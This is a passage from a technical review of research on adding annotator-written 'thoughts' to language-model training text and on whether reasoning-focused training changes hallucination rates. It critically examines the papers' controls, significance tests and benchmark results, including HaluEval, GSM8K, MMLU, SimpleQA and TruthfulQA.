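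Better reasoning is a less likely explanation for the HaluEval gains. When Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write reasoning steps before judging, its accuracy fell from 62.6% to 59.6% on question answering. It rose from 58.5% to 61.2% on summaries, where the model can find a contradiction by comparing the summary with the document. On question answering, where the text did not contain the answer, giving ChatGPT relevant facts from Wikipedia raised its accuracy from 62.6% to 76.8%. These results fit the distinction between derivable and arbitrary facts.

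### The formatting check

Xu and colleagues tested whether their models had merely become better at giving answers in the required form, since GPT-4o is good at following instructions and training on its thoughts might have taught them some of that skill. They checked 200 outputs of Mistral-7B on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge by hand. The control used the correct format in 91% of cases and the annotated copy in 79%. The annotated copy still scored higher on both tests, so they attribute the gains to better reasoning.

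For Mistral-7B on these two tests, the reply is convincing. If anything, formatting errors hid part of the improvement. But the paper gives only a combined rate for the two tests. If the 79% rate applied to ARC-Challenge alone, the annotated copy would have been right in 89% of its usable answers, compared with 72% for the control. A gap that large is hard to believe after 100 training steps. More of the formatting errors probably came from GSM8K, where any number after the answer counts as an error.

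The check did not include TruthfulQA or HaluEval, so it doesn't show whether the controls left many of those questions unanswered. It also omitted CommonsenseQA, where the looping outputs appeared. The annotated copies may have formatted their answers worse on one test and finished them more often on another.

### Shorter thoughts

Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA3-8B on GPT-4o's full-length thoughts, on the shortened ones, and on a third version in which they had shortened only the soft-consistent thoughts. Accuracy is in percent.

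| Test | Control | Full-length thoughts | Only soft-consistent thoughts shortened | All thoughts shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 17.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 | 40.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 57.3 | 54.4 | 57.6 | 64.1 |
| StrategyQA | 58.6 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 62.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 74.6 | 74.9 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 30.0 | 42.8 | 40.4 | 43.3 |
| HaluEval | 43.3 | 46.1 | 51.0 | 51.1 |

The model generally scored higher when trained on shorter thoughts. With full-length thoughts, it scored slightly below the control on CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, so adding explanations doesn't always help. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model gets lost in long thoughts. Output lengths support this. The copy trained on full-length thoughts wrote 345 tokens per CommonsenseQA answer, more than four times as many as the copy trained on short ones, and its wrong answers were longer than its right ones on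 every test for which the paper compares lengths.

GPT-4o-mini could see the actual next word when it shortened the soft-consistent thoughts, so this step changed more than their length. It raised the HaluEval score by 4.9 points but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 2.5. Shortening the exact-match thoughts, which was done without showing the next word, accounts for most of the gain on CommonsenseQA and almost none on HaluEval. It is therefore unclear whether the soft-consistent thoughts improved because they were shorter or because GPT-4o-mini had rewritten them to fit the answer.

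### Explanations or the "unpredictable" label

Xu and colleagues also tested the different kinds of thoughts on Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They first trained each model with only the exact-match thoughts, then with the soft-consistent ones as well, and finally with everything, including the "unpredictable" labels.

On GSM8K, training on exact-match thoughts alone gave the best scores, most clearly for Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B. This makes sense because an exact-match thought in a mathematical text often works like a calculation with a checked result. A soft-consistent thought might indicate only that some number should come next, which is a poor example of arithmetic. On the other five tests, scores generally rose as the researchers added more kinds of thoughts.

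LLaMA2-7B beat its control on TruthfulQA and HaluEval only when the training text included the labels. Xu and colleagues conclude that unpredictable words are fundamental to reducing hallucination. If so, the result counts against their other hypothesis, at least for this model, that explanations reduce hallucination by weakening word associations. It would also make the remedy cheaper, because developers would need only the labels and not a stronger model's explanations. They could perhaps use a model's own loss to find unpredictable words, much as Rho-1 finds tokens to skip.

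The evidence for this is weak. LLaMA2-7B gained 8.5 points on TruthfulQA with the full annotations but only 1.6 on HaluEval, where its final score of 31.8% was far below chance. Xu and colleagues never trained a model on the labels alone, so the labels may work only with explanations. They always added the labels last, so the version with labels also had the most annotations. Since the labels generally raised scores on commonsense and science questions too, their effect wasn't specific to false statements.

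The labels might also have worked for a reason unrelated to uncertainty. A model that has seen a full explanation before every annotated word may learn to write too many explanations and stop addressing the question. One-word labels could teach it to continue its answer instead. Researchers could test this by comparing how often each version finished its answers. They could also place the same number of labels before randomly chosen words. If scores still rose, the models could not have been learning which words are unpredictable.

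### Significance tests

Xu and colleagues tested whether the differences between methods could be due to chance. The accuracies they report are those of LLaMA3-8B, and the tests cover GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. They used McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same questions. If $b$ is the number of questions that only the first model got right and $c$ the number that only the second got right, the basic form of the test computes

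$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

A large value means that one model did better on most of the questions where the two differed. The test converts the value into $p$, the probability of a difference at least that large if the two models were equally good.

On GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, the model trained on shortened thoughts did significantly better than both the control and the model trained on full-length thoughts ($p < 0.001$). On TruthfulQA, both models trained on thoughts beat the control ($p < 0.001$), but the difference between them was not significant ($p = 0.826$). On ARC-Challenge, a test comparing all three models together found no significant difference ($p = 0.202$).

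The $p = 0.03$ that Xu and colleagues report for the difference between full-length thoughts and the control on ARC-Challenge can't be right. The accuracies of 74.91% and 74.57% correspond to 878 and 874 correct answers out of 1,172. If $b$ is the number of questions answered correctly only with full-length thoughts and $c$ the number answered correctly only by the control, then $b - c = 4$ and $b + c$ is at least 4. So $\chi^2 = (b - c)^2/(b + c)$ is at most 4, and $p$ is at least 0.046. The reported value may belong to the comparison between shortened thoughts and the control, where the difference is 34 questions.

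The tests left out HaluEval and StrategyQA. HaluEval has so many questions that even LLaMA2-7B's gain of 1.6 points is unlikely to be sampling noise, but it is unclear what the scores mean. StrategyQA has only 490 questions, so LLaMA3-8B's gain of 3.5 points amounts to 17 questions and could easily be chance.

McNemar's test also can't account for random variation between training runs. Two copies of a model can score somewhat differently if they are trained on the same text in a different order, and the paper reports only one score for each model and type of text. The agreement across five models partly addresses this, but confirming the smaller gains and the results on individual kinds of thoughts would require repeated training runs.

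### Annotation or distillation?

The raw-text control accounts for the effect of the 6,000 documents but not of training on GPT-4o's writing. The shortened thoughts total about 1.1 million tokens written by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to answer questions. The annotated copies often began a thought with "The context asks" or "The context discusses", a style they probably learned from these models. A base model could learn from such text to identify the question and choose an answer, which would raise its test scores even if it learned nothing about why one word follows another.

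A better control would add the same amount of other GPT-4o text, such as summaries or paraphrases, to the same documents. Another would keep the thoughts but attach them to the wrong words. If a model trained on either version did as well as one trained on the real annotations, the explanations themselves would not be the cause of the gain. Xu and colleagues ran neither control. They describe distillation as a first step and suggest that people, or the model in training, could write the thoughts instead. Using thoughts written by the same model that trains on them, as in Rationalyst, would rule out help from a stronger model.

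The results also omit scores for the five base models before the extra training. Without those scores, a 10-point advantage over the control could mean either that the annotated text improved the model by 10 points, or that training on raw text made the model 10 points worse and the thoughts prevented the damage. Shen and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, note that further training on raw text can make models worse at following instructions, and five of the six tests required the model to copy a format from examples.

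Scores from other papers can't replace the missing score for the untouched model because they depend so much on the prompt. Quiet-STaR reports 5.9% on GSM8K for the untouched Mistral 7B, while the control in this experiment, Mistral 7B trained on raw text, scored 16.5%. When Shen and colleagues later tested Thoughts of Words on two models that could already follow instructions, they did include untouched copies, and both scored higher on TruthfulQA than the copies trained on annotated text.

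## 2025 to 2026: longer thoughts and larger training runs

Thoughts of Words attached at most 15 words of explanation to a single word and used fewer than 10 million tokens of training text. In 2025 and 2026, researchers wrote thoughts about whole passages and documents, and some trained on 100 billion tokens or more. A thought of several hundred words can set out a proof or a legal argument that would not fit into 15. These projects also let the annotator model read the text it was explaining, which brings back the risk that it makes up a reason for something nobody could have predicted.

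### Thoughts placed before a passage

A published text usually omits the thinking behind it. In *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) tried to reconstruct that thinking for 150,000 short scientific and mathematical texts and 150,000 passages from US court opinions. They had an annotator model, Google's Gemma2-9B-it, read each text and write what its author might have been thinking, including background knowledge, decisions and checks for mistakes. They then put these thoughts before the text, between two tags. The added thoughts increased the scientific collection from 36.8 million to 85.8 million tokens and the legal one from 28.3 million to 66.5 million.

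The researchers call further training on such text Reasoning CPT (continual pretraining). They applied it to the base model Gemma2-9B and, for each collection, trained a control on the raw text. They tested the resulting models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic and professional subjects. GPT-4o sorted the questions by difficulty. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Further training | All questions | Science and mathematics | Easiest questions | Hardest questions |
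|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 64.0 | 83.9 | 41.3 |
| Law, raw text | 66.7 | 66.2 | 82.4 | 44.6 |
| Law, with thoughts | 68.1 | 68.3 | 82.9 | 52.5 |
| Science, raw text | 67.3 | 67.0 | 83.8 | 43.9 |
| Science, with thoughts | 69.1 | 69.4 | 85.1 | 51.8 |

Training on thoughts about legal texts also improved results on science questions, which suggests that the model learned something more general than legal facts. Ishibashi and colleagues report a gain of 4.3 points over the original model, but training on the raw legal text produced about half of that gain. On the hardest questions, the thoughts added 7.9 points over the control in both subjects.

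The copies trained on annotated text were also ahead after the same number of tokens, so extra training alone doesn't explain the result. The annotator was no larger than the model in training, but it had already been post-trained and could solve 81.2% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt. Some of that skill may have passed into the thoughts it wrote. The test prompts also contained examples with tagged thoughts, a format that appeared only in the annotated training text.

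### How a model can improve its own thoughts

In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) first used GPT-4o-mini as the annotator, then a small model. They cut mathematical web pages into passages of about eight sentences. Given each passage and the text before it, GPT-4o-mini wrote the missing background knowledge and reasoning that connected the two.

They then continued training TinyLlama, a base model with 1.1 billion parameters. The original text had 480 million tokens and the thoughts about 1.1 billion. In each version of the experiment, they trained the model on 8 billion tokens in total, repeating the text as needed. MATH, in the table below, is a set of mathematics problems harder than those in GSM8K. Scores are in percent.

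| Training text | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU, science subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original text, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 | 27.3 |
| 8 billion tokens of different raw text | 11.2 | 13.3 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases with reasoning steps | 19.4 | 21.1 | 34.5 |
| Thoughts mixed with unrelated passages, without tags | 22.4 | 20.2 | 33.3 |
| Thoughts paired with their passages | 25.4 | 33.6 | 35.9 |

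The paraphrases are a control that the Thoughts of Words experiment lacked. GPT-4o-mini wrote a similar amount of text for both versions, so the advantage of thoughts over paraphrases can't come merely from training on a stronger model's writing. Training on thoughts mixed with unrelated passages still produced about 85% of the gain over repeated raw text on MATH and about half on GSM8K, so much of that gain did not require the thoughts to explain the passages next to them.

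Part of the remaining advantage depends on the test format. Ruan and colleagues let the model trained on paired thoughts reason between its special tags. When they made it reason in ordinary text instead, it scored 20.3% on MATH and 23.0% on GSM8K, close to the version trained on unrelated passages. Those scores may understate the model's ability, since it had learned to reason between tags. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence that models benefit from training on worked reasoning than that they benefit from learning why a particular passage follows from the text before it.

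To rely less on GPT-4o-mini, Ruan and colleagues developed a procedure called Bootstrapping Latent Thoughts. They used GPT-4o-mini's thoughts for only a first batch of 240 million tokens. When training TinyLlama on this batch, they randomly placed each thought before or after its passage, so the model learned both to write a thought before seeing a passage and to infer one after reading it.

One round then works as follows:

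1. The model reads each passage in a new collection of 1.92 billion tokens and writes four candidate thoughts.
2. It calculates a weight for each candidate from its own probabilities.
3. A program picks one candidate at random, with chances proportional to the weights.
4. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original TinyLlama on the passages and the selected thoughts. This copy writes the thoughts for the next round.

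With $c$ for the earlier text, $x$ for the passage and $z$ for a candidate thought, the weight is

$$w(z) = \frac{P(z \mid c)\; P(x \mid c, z)}{Q(z \mid c, x)}.$$

$P(z \mid c)$ is the probability of writing the thought before seeing the passage, $P(x \mid c, z)$ is the probability of the passage given the thought, and $Q(z \mid c, x)$ is the probability of writing the thought after seeing the passage. Suppose the earlier text is "The concert began at 7 pm and lasted 3 hours" and the passage is "At 10 Ilse took a taxi home." With invented probabilities, four candidates might compare like this:

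| Candidate thought | $P(z \mid c)$ | $P(x \mid c, z)$ | $Q(z \mid c, x)$ | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 pm plus 3 hours is 10 pm. | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0050 | 59% |
| People go home after a concert. | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.0020 | 24% |
| The hall was full. | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0010 | 12% |
| At 10 Ilse will take a taxi home. | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.00045 | 5% |

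The last candidate makes the passage almost certain, but it gets the lowest weight because the model would have been very unlikely to write it without seeing the passage. An unfamiliar birthday works similarly. Before reading the passage, the model has a 1 in 365 chance of putting the right date in its thought. Afterwards, it can copy the date into its thought, which makes the date in the passage certain. Leaving aside the wording, that thought's weight is 1/365. An irrelevant thought has the same weight because the date in the passage still has a probability of 1/365, so a thought gains no advantage by revealing an arbitrary fact.

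Accuracy on MATH rose over three rounds and levelled off in the fourth. The copies did better than models trained on raw text, including one with the same total amount of training. Generating more candidates per passage also helped. Accuracy on GSM8K fell over the rounds, but it stayed above that of the raw-text models, and the decline disappeared after training on similar problems. Ruan and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematical text made the model worse at understanding ordinary language.

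### Thoughts after a document

*Thinking Augmented Pre-Training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler method on a much larger scale. An annotator model reads up to 2,000 tokens of a document and simulates an expert's thinking about its difficult and informative parts. This simulated thinking, which can run to 8,000 tokens, is added after the document, and training uses the ordinary next-word loss on both.

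One document in their data is a single sentence stating that 890 is the largest whole number $n$ such that $n + 10$ divides $n^3 + 100$. The 1,054-token thought about it uses the remainder theorem to show that $n + 10$ must divide 900, so the largest possible $n$ is 890. Because the thought comes after the document, it can't help the model predict "890" when the number first appears. But the number appears again at the end of the derivation, where the earlier steps make it predictable.

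The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. The control's training data contained only raw documents, while the other model's contained documents followed by thoughts. Because the thoughts used up much of the second model's token budget, the control's data included about three times as many documents.

The table compares both with two of Meta's base models. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. Scores are in percent.

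| Model | Training tokens | GSM8K | MATH | BoolQ | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-text control | 100 billion | 19.2 | 9.1 | 66.5 | 26.2 | 10.3 |
| With thoughts | 100 billion | 50.1 | 21.8 | 75.0 | 46.7 | 26.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2 trillion | 11.7 | 3.0 | 72.8 | 40.0 | 16.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 15 trillion | 47.0 | 14.1 | 83.5 | 57.6 | 31.8 |

The gains are much too large to be due to chance. But as in the Thoughts of Words experiment, outputs without a recognisable answer counted as wrong, which may have lowered the control's scores. In a smaller experiment with 10 billion tokens of original text, the control scored 12.8% on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%. The model trained with thoughts scored 33.7%, but some of the improvement may come from it finishing more answers.

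The advantage persisted after further training on 350,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The model trained with thoughts then scored 82.4% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, and the control scored 33.8%. This is good evidence that the method improves mathematical problem solving, although the model trained with thoughts had already been trained on a lot of similar text.

Wang and colleagues also used the method for mid-training. They trained one copy of LLaMA-3.2-3B on 40 billion more tokens of raw text and another on 40 billion more tokens of annotated text, then trained both on the same worked solutions. The annotated-text copy scored 72.0% on MATH-500. The raw-text copy scored 59.8%, the same as a copy with no mid-training, so the annotations improved the model rather than only preventing damage from further training on raw text.

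### Reasoning and stored knowledge

The model trained with thoughts slightly outperformed LLaMA-3.1-8B on GSM8K with 150 times fewer training tokens, but it trailed by 10.9 points on MMLU. A natural explanation is that models can learn to reason from relatively few examples but need to see each fact in training. A worked division teaches steps that apply to other numbers, whereas a document about one composer's birthplace doesn't teach the model where another composer was born. Adding a long thought to that document also uses training that could have gone to other documents.

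This fits the finding of Kandpal and colleagues that accuracy on a fact rises with the number of relevant training documents. But the comparison with LLaMA-3.1-8B is only suggestive, because Wang and colleagues trained mostly on mathematical web pages, which favours GSM8K over MMLU, an exam that includes law and history. Their own control also showed the opposite pattern, doing far worse on MMLU even though it was trained on three times as many documents and so had more chances to learn facts.

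MMLU is a poor measure of stored knowledge because many of its questions also require reasoning, and the models had to write out their reasoning before answering. After training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the model trained with thoughts scored 59.8% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 43.6% for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own assistant version. Better reasoning, or practice at finishing long answers, is a more likely reason for the higher score than added knowledge, because a few hundred thousand solutions in mathematics, code and science could not have filled in all the facts that the smaller training run had missed.

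Short factual questions separate the two effects better, and *REER-PT* (Que, Shi and colleagues, 2026) included such a test. Its method looks for sentences that are hard to predict, and an annotator model then excludes those that introduce arbitrary names, dates or outside facts. For each remaining sentence, the annotator writes a note, usually of 500 to 1,000 words, explaining how the text from there on follows from what came before. It then rewrites the note piece by piece and keeps the version that makes this text most predictable.

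The selection rule scores a note only by how well it predicts the text that follows. Unlike the weight that Ruan and colleagues use, the score doesn't include how hard the note itself would have been to predict. A note could therefore score well by revealing the text that follows, so Que and colleagues need a separate check to remove such notes. The final notes reduced the average loss per token on the text they explain from 3.21 to 3.02.

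Adding the notes expanded a collection of text from 23 billion tokens to 42 billion. Que and colleagues combined each version, with and without notes, with 500 billion tokens of ordinary text and trained a 680-million-parameter model on each mixture. The model trained with notes scored 2.07 points higher than the other on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 1.50 points higher on MATH. On Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored only slightly higher, at 34.2% compared with 33.7%. It scored 1.8 to 2.7 points lower on three programming tests, apparently because it mixed explanations into its code.

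With one training run per version, the half-point gain in factual recall could easily be chance. A gain this small is also about what one would expect if explanations mostly help with derivable text. The researchers report only a single score, so the result doesn't show whether the model made fewer false statements or abstained more often.

Restating facts may help more than explaining them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a Russian base model, describes training text that includes question-and-answer pairs, such as one about the century in which Saint Petersburg was founded. In a short experiment, the new text improved a factual score by about 6 points over an older training collection. Longer runs with much more text did not bring the expected gains. The report still lists such additions, along with better collection and filtering of documents, among the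 main reasons the final model improved on factual questions.

### Reinforcement learning before post-training

Next-word training teaches a model to imitate an annotator's thoughts whether or not they are useful. The second part of *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) adds a stage that rewards useful thoughts. The experiments used Llama-3-8B and a mixture of general and mathematical web text.

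The annotator, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, inserts thoughts into each stretch of text wherever it judges them appropriate. The 8-billion-parameter model first trains on half of this text in the ordinary way, then on the other half by reinforcement learning. In this second stage, it receives only the beginning of each stretch, writes its own thought and then continues the text. The reward is 1 if gpt-oss-120b judges that the continuation matches the original well enough, and 0 otherwise.

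Finally, all versions go through the same post-training, which is reinforcement learning on about 14,000 mathematics questions with checkable answers. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training before post-training | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| Raw text | 10.0% | 16.5% |
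| Text with thoughts | 22.2% | 34.8% |
| Text with thoughts, then reinforcement learning | 33.9% | 38.4% |

The paper's headline result is a rise from 12% to 38%, a factor of 3.2, or 2.3 when compared with the raw-text control. Most of that gain came from ordinary training on annotated text. Reinforcement learning on the thoughts added 11.7 points at first, but only 3.6 remained after post-training, probably because post-training teaches some of the same skills.

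The low starting scores also make the improvement look larger. Llama-3-8B solved only 1.2% of GSM8K problems in this test, whereas the closely related LLaMA-3.1-8B solved 47.0% when Wang and colleagues put solved examples in the prompt. On GPQA-Diamond, the untouched model scored 20.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce correct answers that a model produces, so a model that almost never produces one is at a severe disadvantage.

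The results for Qwen3-8B, a stronger base model, support this explanation. Training on annotated text lowered its score, and reinforcement learning on the thoughts brought it back to about where it started. Tan and colleagues' printed averages for this model don't match the individual scores they report. Recalculated from those scores, the averages are 59.0% for the untouched model, 47.4% after raw text, 42.9% after annotated text and 59.5% after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues also found smaller gains for Qwen models than for LLaMA models and suggest that Qwen's pretraining already contained more reasoning. If so, the large gains on older base models may overstate what annotation would add to a current one.

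Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) provide separate evidence in *Front-Loading Reasoning* that early training on reasoning has lasting benefits. They trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, and for some of the models they replaced a fifth of the usual text with questions and reasoned answers. Those models kept their advantage through post-training, and the others did not catch up even with more intensive later training on worked solutions. But the added material consisted of separate exercises, so the result doesn't show that explanations inserted into documents are especially useful.

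### Cost and the annotator's contribution

Writing the thoughts can take as much computation as training on them. Wang and colleagues report using about 20,000 processor-hours on A100s to produce enough annotated text for 100 billion training tokens. Training one of their 8-billion-parameter models took about a week on 32 MI300 processors, which are newer and faster, or roughly 5,400 processor-hours. But developers can reuse the annotated text for other models and can split the writing among many separate machines.

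Selecting thoughts takes additional compute. In each round of the procedure by Ruan and colleagues, a model writes about 18 billion tokens of candidate thoughts and keeps about 4.6 billion. The method by Tan and colleagues requires a 120-billion-parameter model to judge every continuation during reinforcement learning. Models trained on long thoughts also tend to write long thoughts when answering, so each answer takes more compute. The models trained by Ishibashi and colleagues limited this increase somewhat by writing shorter thoughts for easy questions.

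The number of training tokens does not include those used to train the annotator. For the experiment with 100 billion tokens, Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the annotator, a recent open model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens. Some of the apparent reduction in training tokens compared with LLaMA-3.1-8B therefore comes from knowledge and skill that Qwen3-8B had already acquired from far more tokens.

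A larger annotator isn't always better. In the mid-training experiment with LLaMA-3.2-3B, replacing a 7-billion-parameter annotator with a 1.5-billion-parameter one raised the final MATH-500 score from 72.0% to 75.5%. Both annotators had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so distillation could still explain the benefit of their annotations. Gains from self-written thoughts are better evidence that a model can improve without a stronger annotator, though TinyLlama still needed examples from GPT-4o-mini to begin.

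*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) raises the same concern. In its experiments, inserting thoughts of about 424 tokens between pieces of a document helped models predict new text better than adding paraphrases did. But according to the paper, distillation is a greater concern with thoughts, because a strong annotator can add more of its own knowledge to them than to paraphrases. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) describes an even larger collection, in which adding plans and deliberation expanded 1.8 million papers from 30 billion to 60 billion tokens. Compared with training on the same papers as plain text, training on the expanded versions improved writing but only preserved general reasoning.

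### Facts and false statements in the thoughts

None of the four main methods came with a test of hallucination or abstention.

| Work | Annotator | Training text | Main tests | Hallucination or abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishibashi and colleagues | Gemma2-9B-it | 86 million tokens (science) or 67 million (law), with thoughts | MMLU, GSM8K | Not measured |
| Ruan and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, then the model itself | 480 million tokens plus 1.1 billion of thoughts; 1.92 billion plus thoughts per round | MATH, GSM8K, MMLU science subjects | Not measured |
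| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B or smaller models | 100 billion tokens with thoughts | Mathematics, code, MMLU and other exams | Not measured |
| Tan and colleagues, part 2 | gpt-oss-120b | Up to 11 billion tokens | Mathematics, GPQA-Diamond | Not measured |

Tan and colleagues test factuality and abstention elsewhere in the paper, but for different training methods. In the method described here, a continuation that honestly declined to give a birthday would presumably earn no reward, because it wouldn't match the original text.

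Long thoughts can also introduce falsehoods that were not in the original documents. Wang and colleagues print a thought about a news item on the rediscovery of a rare pigeon in Papua New Guinea, in which the annotator wrote that "pheasants are usually flightless, but pigeons are flightless too". Both claims are false. The method doesn't check thoughts for accuracy, so the model trains on such errors.

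In the same thought, the annotator expressed uncertainty about where Fergusson Island is, although the news item places it in Papua New Guinea. A model might learn from such sentences to admit uncertainty, but it could just as easily learn to express doubt as a habit of style, because the doubt here has nothing to do with whether the information is available.

The thoughts about court opinions have the opposite problem. In one example from Ishibashi and colleagues, the imagined author tries to remember the terms of a protective order and promptly recalls what it covers. The annotator could fill in the answer because it had access to the opinion. In such passages, attempts to remember succeed even where nothing earlier in the text supplies the fact. Training on many of them might encourage a model to invent an answer when it can't recall one.

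## 2025 to 2026: whether training on written reasoning makes factual answers more reliable

The projects that added long thoughts to pretraining text tested their models mostly on mathematics and exams, so their results don't show whether a model that reasons better also states fewer falsehoods. Researchers have examined this question more directly in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before each answer. Developers produce these models in post-training, through supervised training on worked solutions, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, or both.

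Almost none of these studies changed the pretraining text, so they apply to annotated pretraining only by analogy. The closest analogy is supervised training on reasoning traces, because it uses the same next-word loss as pretraining, on text that a stronger model wrote.

### More errors on three hallucination tests

In May 2025, Li and Ng compared six pairs of models. In each pair, only one model had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning traces. They used TruthfulQA with written answers, HaluEval with two candidate answers to choose from, and HalluQA, a set of misleading questions in Chinese. The reasoning models made more errors on all three tests. The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct answers for three of the pairs and for two OpenAI models outside the six pairs. The reasoning model is in the lower row of each pair.

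| Model | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.2 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.6 | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.8 | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.1 | 26.4 | 36.7 | 12.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 89.1 | 8.8 | 14.6 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
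| o1 | 96.4 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |

The distilled models are much better at mathematics than their counterparts but far worse on every hallucination test, which is strong evidence that better reasoning doesn't automatically reduce false statements. But o1 beat GPT-4o on every measure, so better reasoning doesn't always increase them either.

The distilled models' scores probably exaggerate the damage. Guessing between two candidates on HaluEval gives 50%, so a model that merely lacked the facts would not score 11.6%. As in the Thoughts of Words experiment, many outputs may have contained no usable answer. DeepSeek also trained at least some of its distilled models from base models, but Li and Ng compared them with finished assistants that other developers had made from those bases, so the comparison isn't strictly before and after.

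Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval cases that DeepSeek-V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to incorrect reasoning steps. Because the sample includes only cases R1 got wrong, it leaves out questions on which reasoning prevented an error.

Their theoretical explanation concerns the reward. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and only correct answers earn a reward. The variance of the training signal relative to its squared average is then

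$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p^2} = \frac{1-p}{p},$$

which is 1 when $p = 0.5$ and 99 when $p = 0.01$. On hard questions, training is therefore very noisy. Li and Ng add that the model has to keep trying varied answers to find a rewarded one, and that a model which always gives the same wrong answer receives no signal to change it.

These difficulties apply to mathematics as much as to facts, yet mathematics scores rose. They also can't explain the largest drops in the table, because the distilled models learned from R1's traces without reinforcement learning of their own.

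### Better recall after the full training sequence

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, reached a more favourable conclusion in the same month. They tested how well models answered from memory on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, a set of nearly 18,000 trivia questions. They grouped reasoning models by how developers had trained them. The table shows two examples from each group, with percent accuracy for the comparison model and then the reasoning model.

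| Post-training | Models compared | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8, 28.5 | 76.8, 79.0 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-32B-Base, GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4, 9.0 | 68.1, 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-7B, DeepMath-Zero | 5.3, 5.9 | 54.5, 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7, 5.9 | 64.1, 58.5 |
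| Supervised only | LLaMA-3.1-8B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2, 3.9 | 63.2, 47.2 |
| Supervised only | Qwen3-14B-Base, Qwen3-14B | 7.8, 5.2 | 60.6, 62.3 |

All four models trained with the full sequence did better on both tests, while all eight models trained with only one stage lost accuracy on at least one test. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence reduces hallucination and partial versions increase it.

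The evidence for the full sequence is weaker than it appears. Only GLM-4-Z1-32B is compared with the model it was trained from. DeepSeek-R1 is compared with another finished assistant, and GLM-4-Z1-9B with a related model, because the developer never released the original. Yao and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B with its written reasoning switched on and off, which measures the effect of reasoning at answer time, not the effect of training. Developers also tend to use the full sequence for their flagship models, which get better data and more computation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they trained no models themselves and couldn't control for such differences.

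Accuracy also doesn't separate false answers from abstentions, and some of the lost accuracy came from models that never finished answering. DeepMath-Zero, for example, repeated the same supposed line of television dialogue until it ran out of space. Such repetition occurred in 17.8% of its failures on SimpleQA, compared with 5.6% of GLM-4-Z1-32B's.

The two studies disagree about DeepSeek-R1, but their tests measure different abilities. SimpleQA and TriviaQA measure recall, and a long search through related facts can help with that. TruthfulQA and HaluEval measure whether a model rejects plausible falsehoods, and a long search may turn up reasons to believe them. R1 could be better at recall and worse at rejecting falsehoods. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes whether the full sequence increases hallucination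 as still under debate.

Yao and colleagues also measured calibration. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times and compared how often the most common answer recurred with how often it was right. The average gap fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B. It rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B.

They say a further test shows that models with partial training lose information about their own uncertainty. A small classifier uses a model's internal state to predict whether the model will answer correctly. But nine of the ten classifier accuracies they report are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores. One is 15.5%, which is implausible for a two-way prediction, since reversing every prediction would give 84.5%. The table probably contains the wrong numbers, so it can't support the claim.

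### The same model with and without thinking

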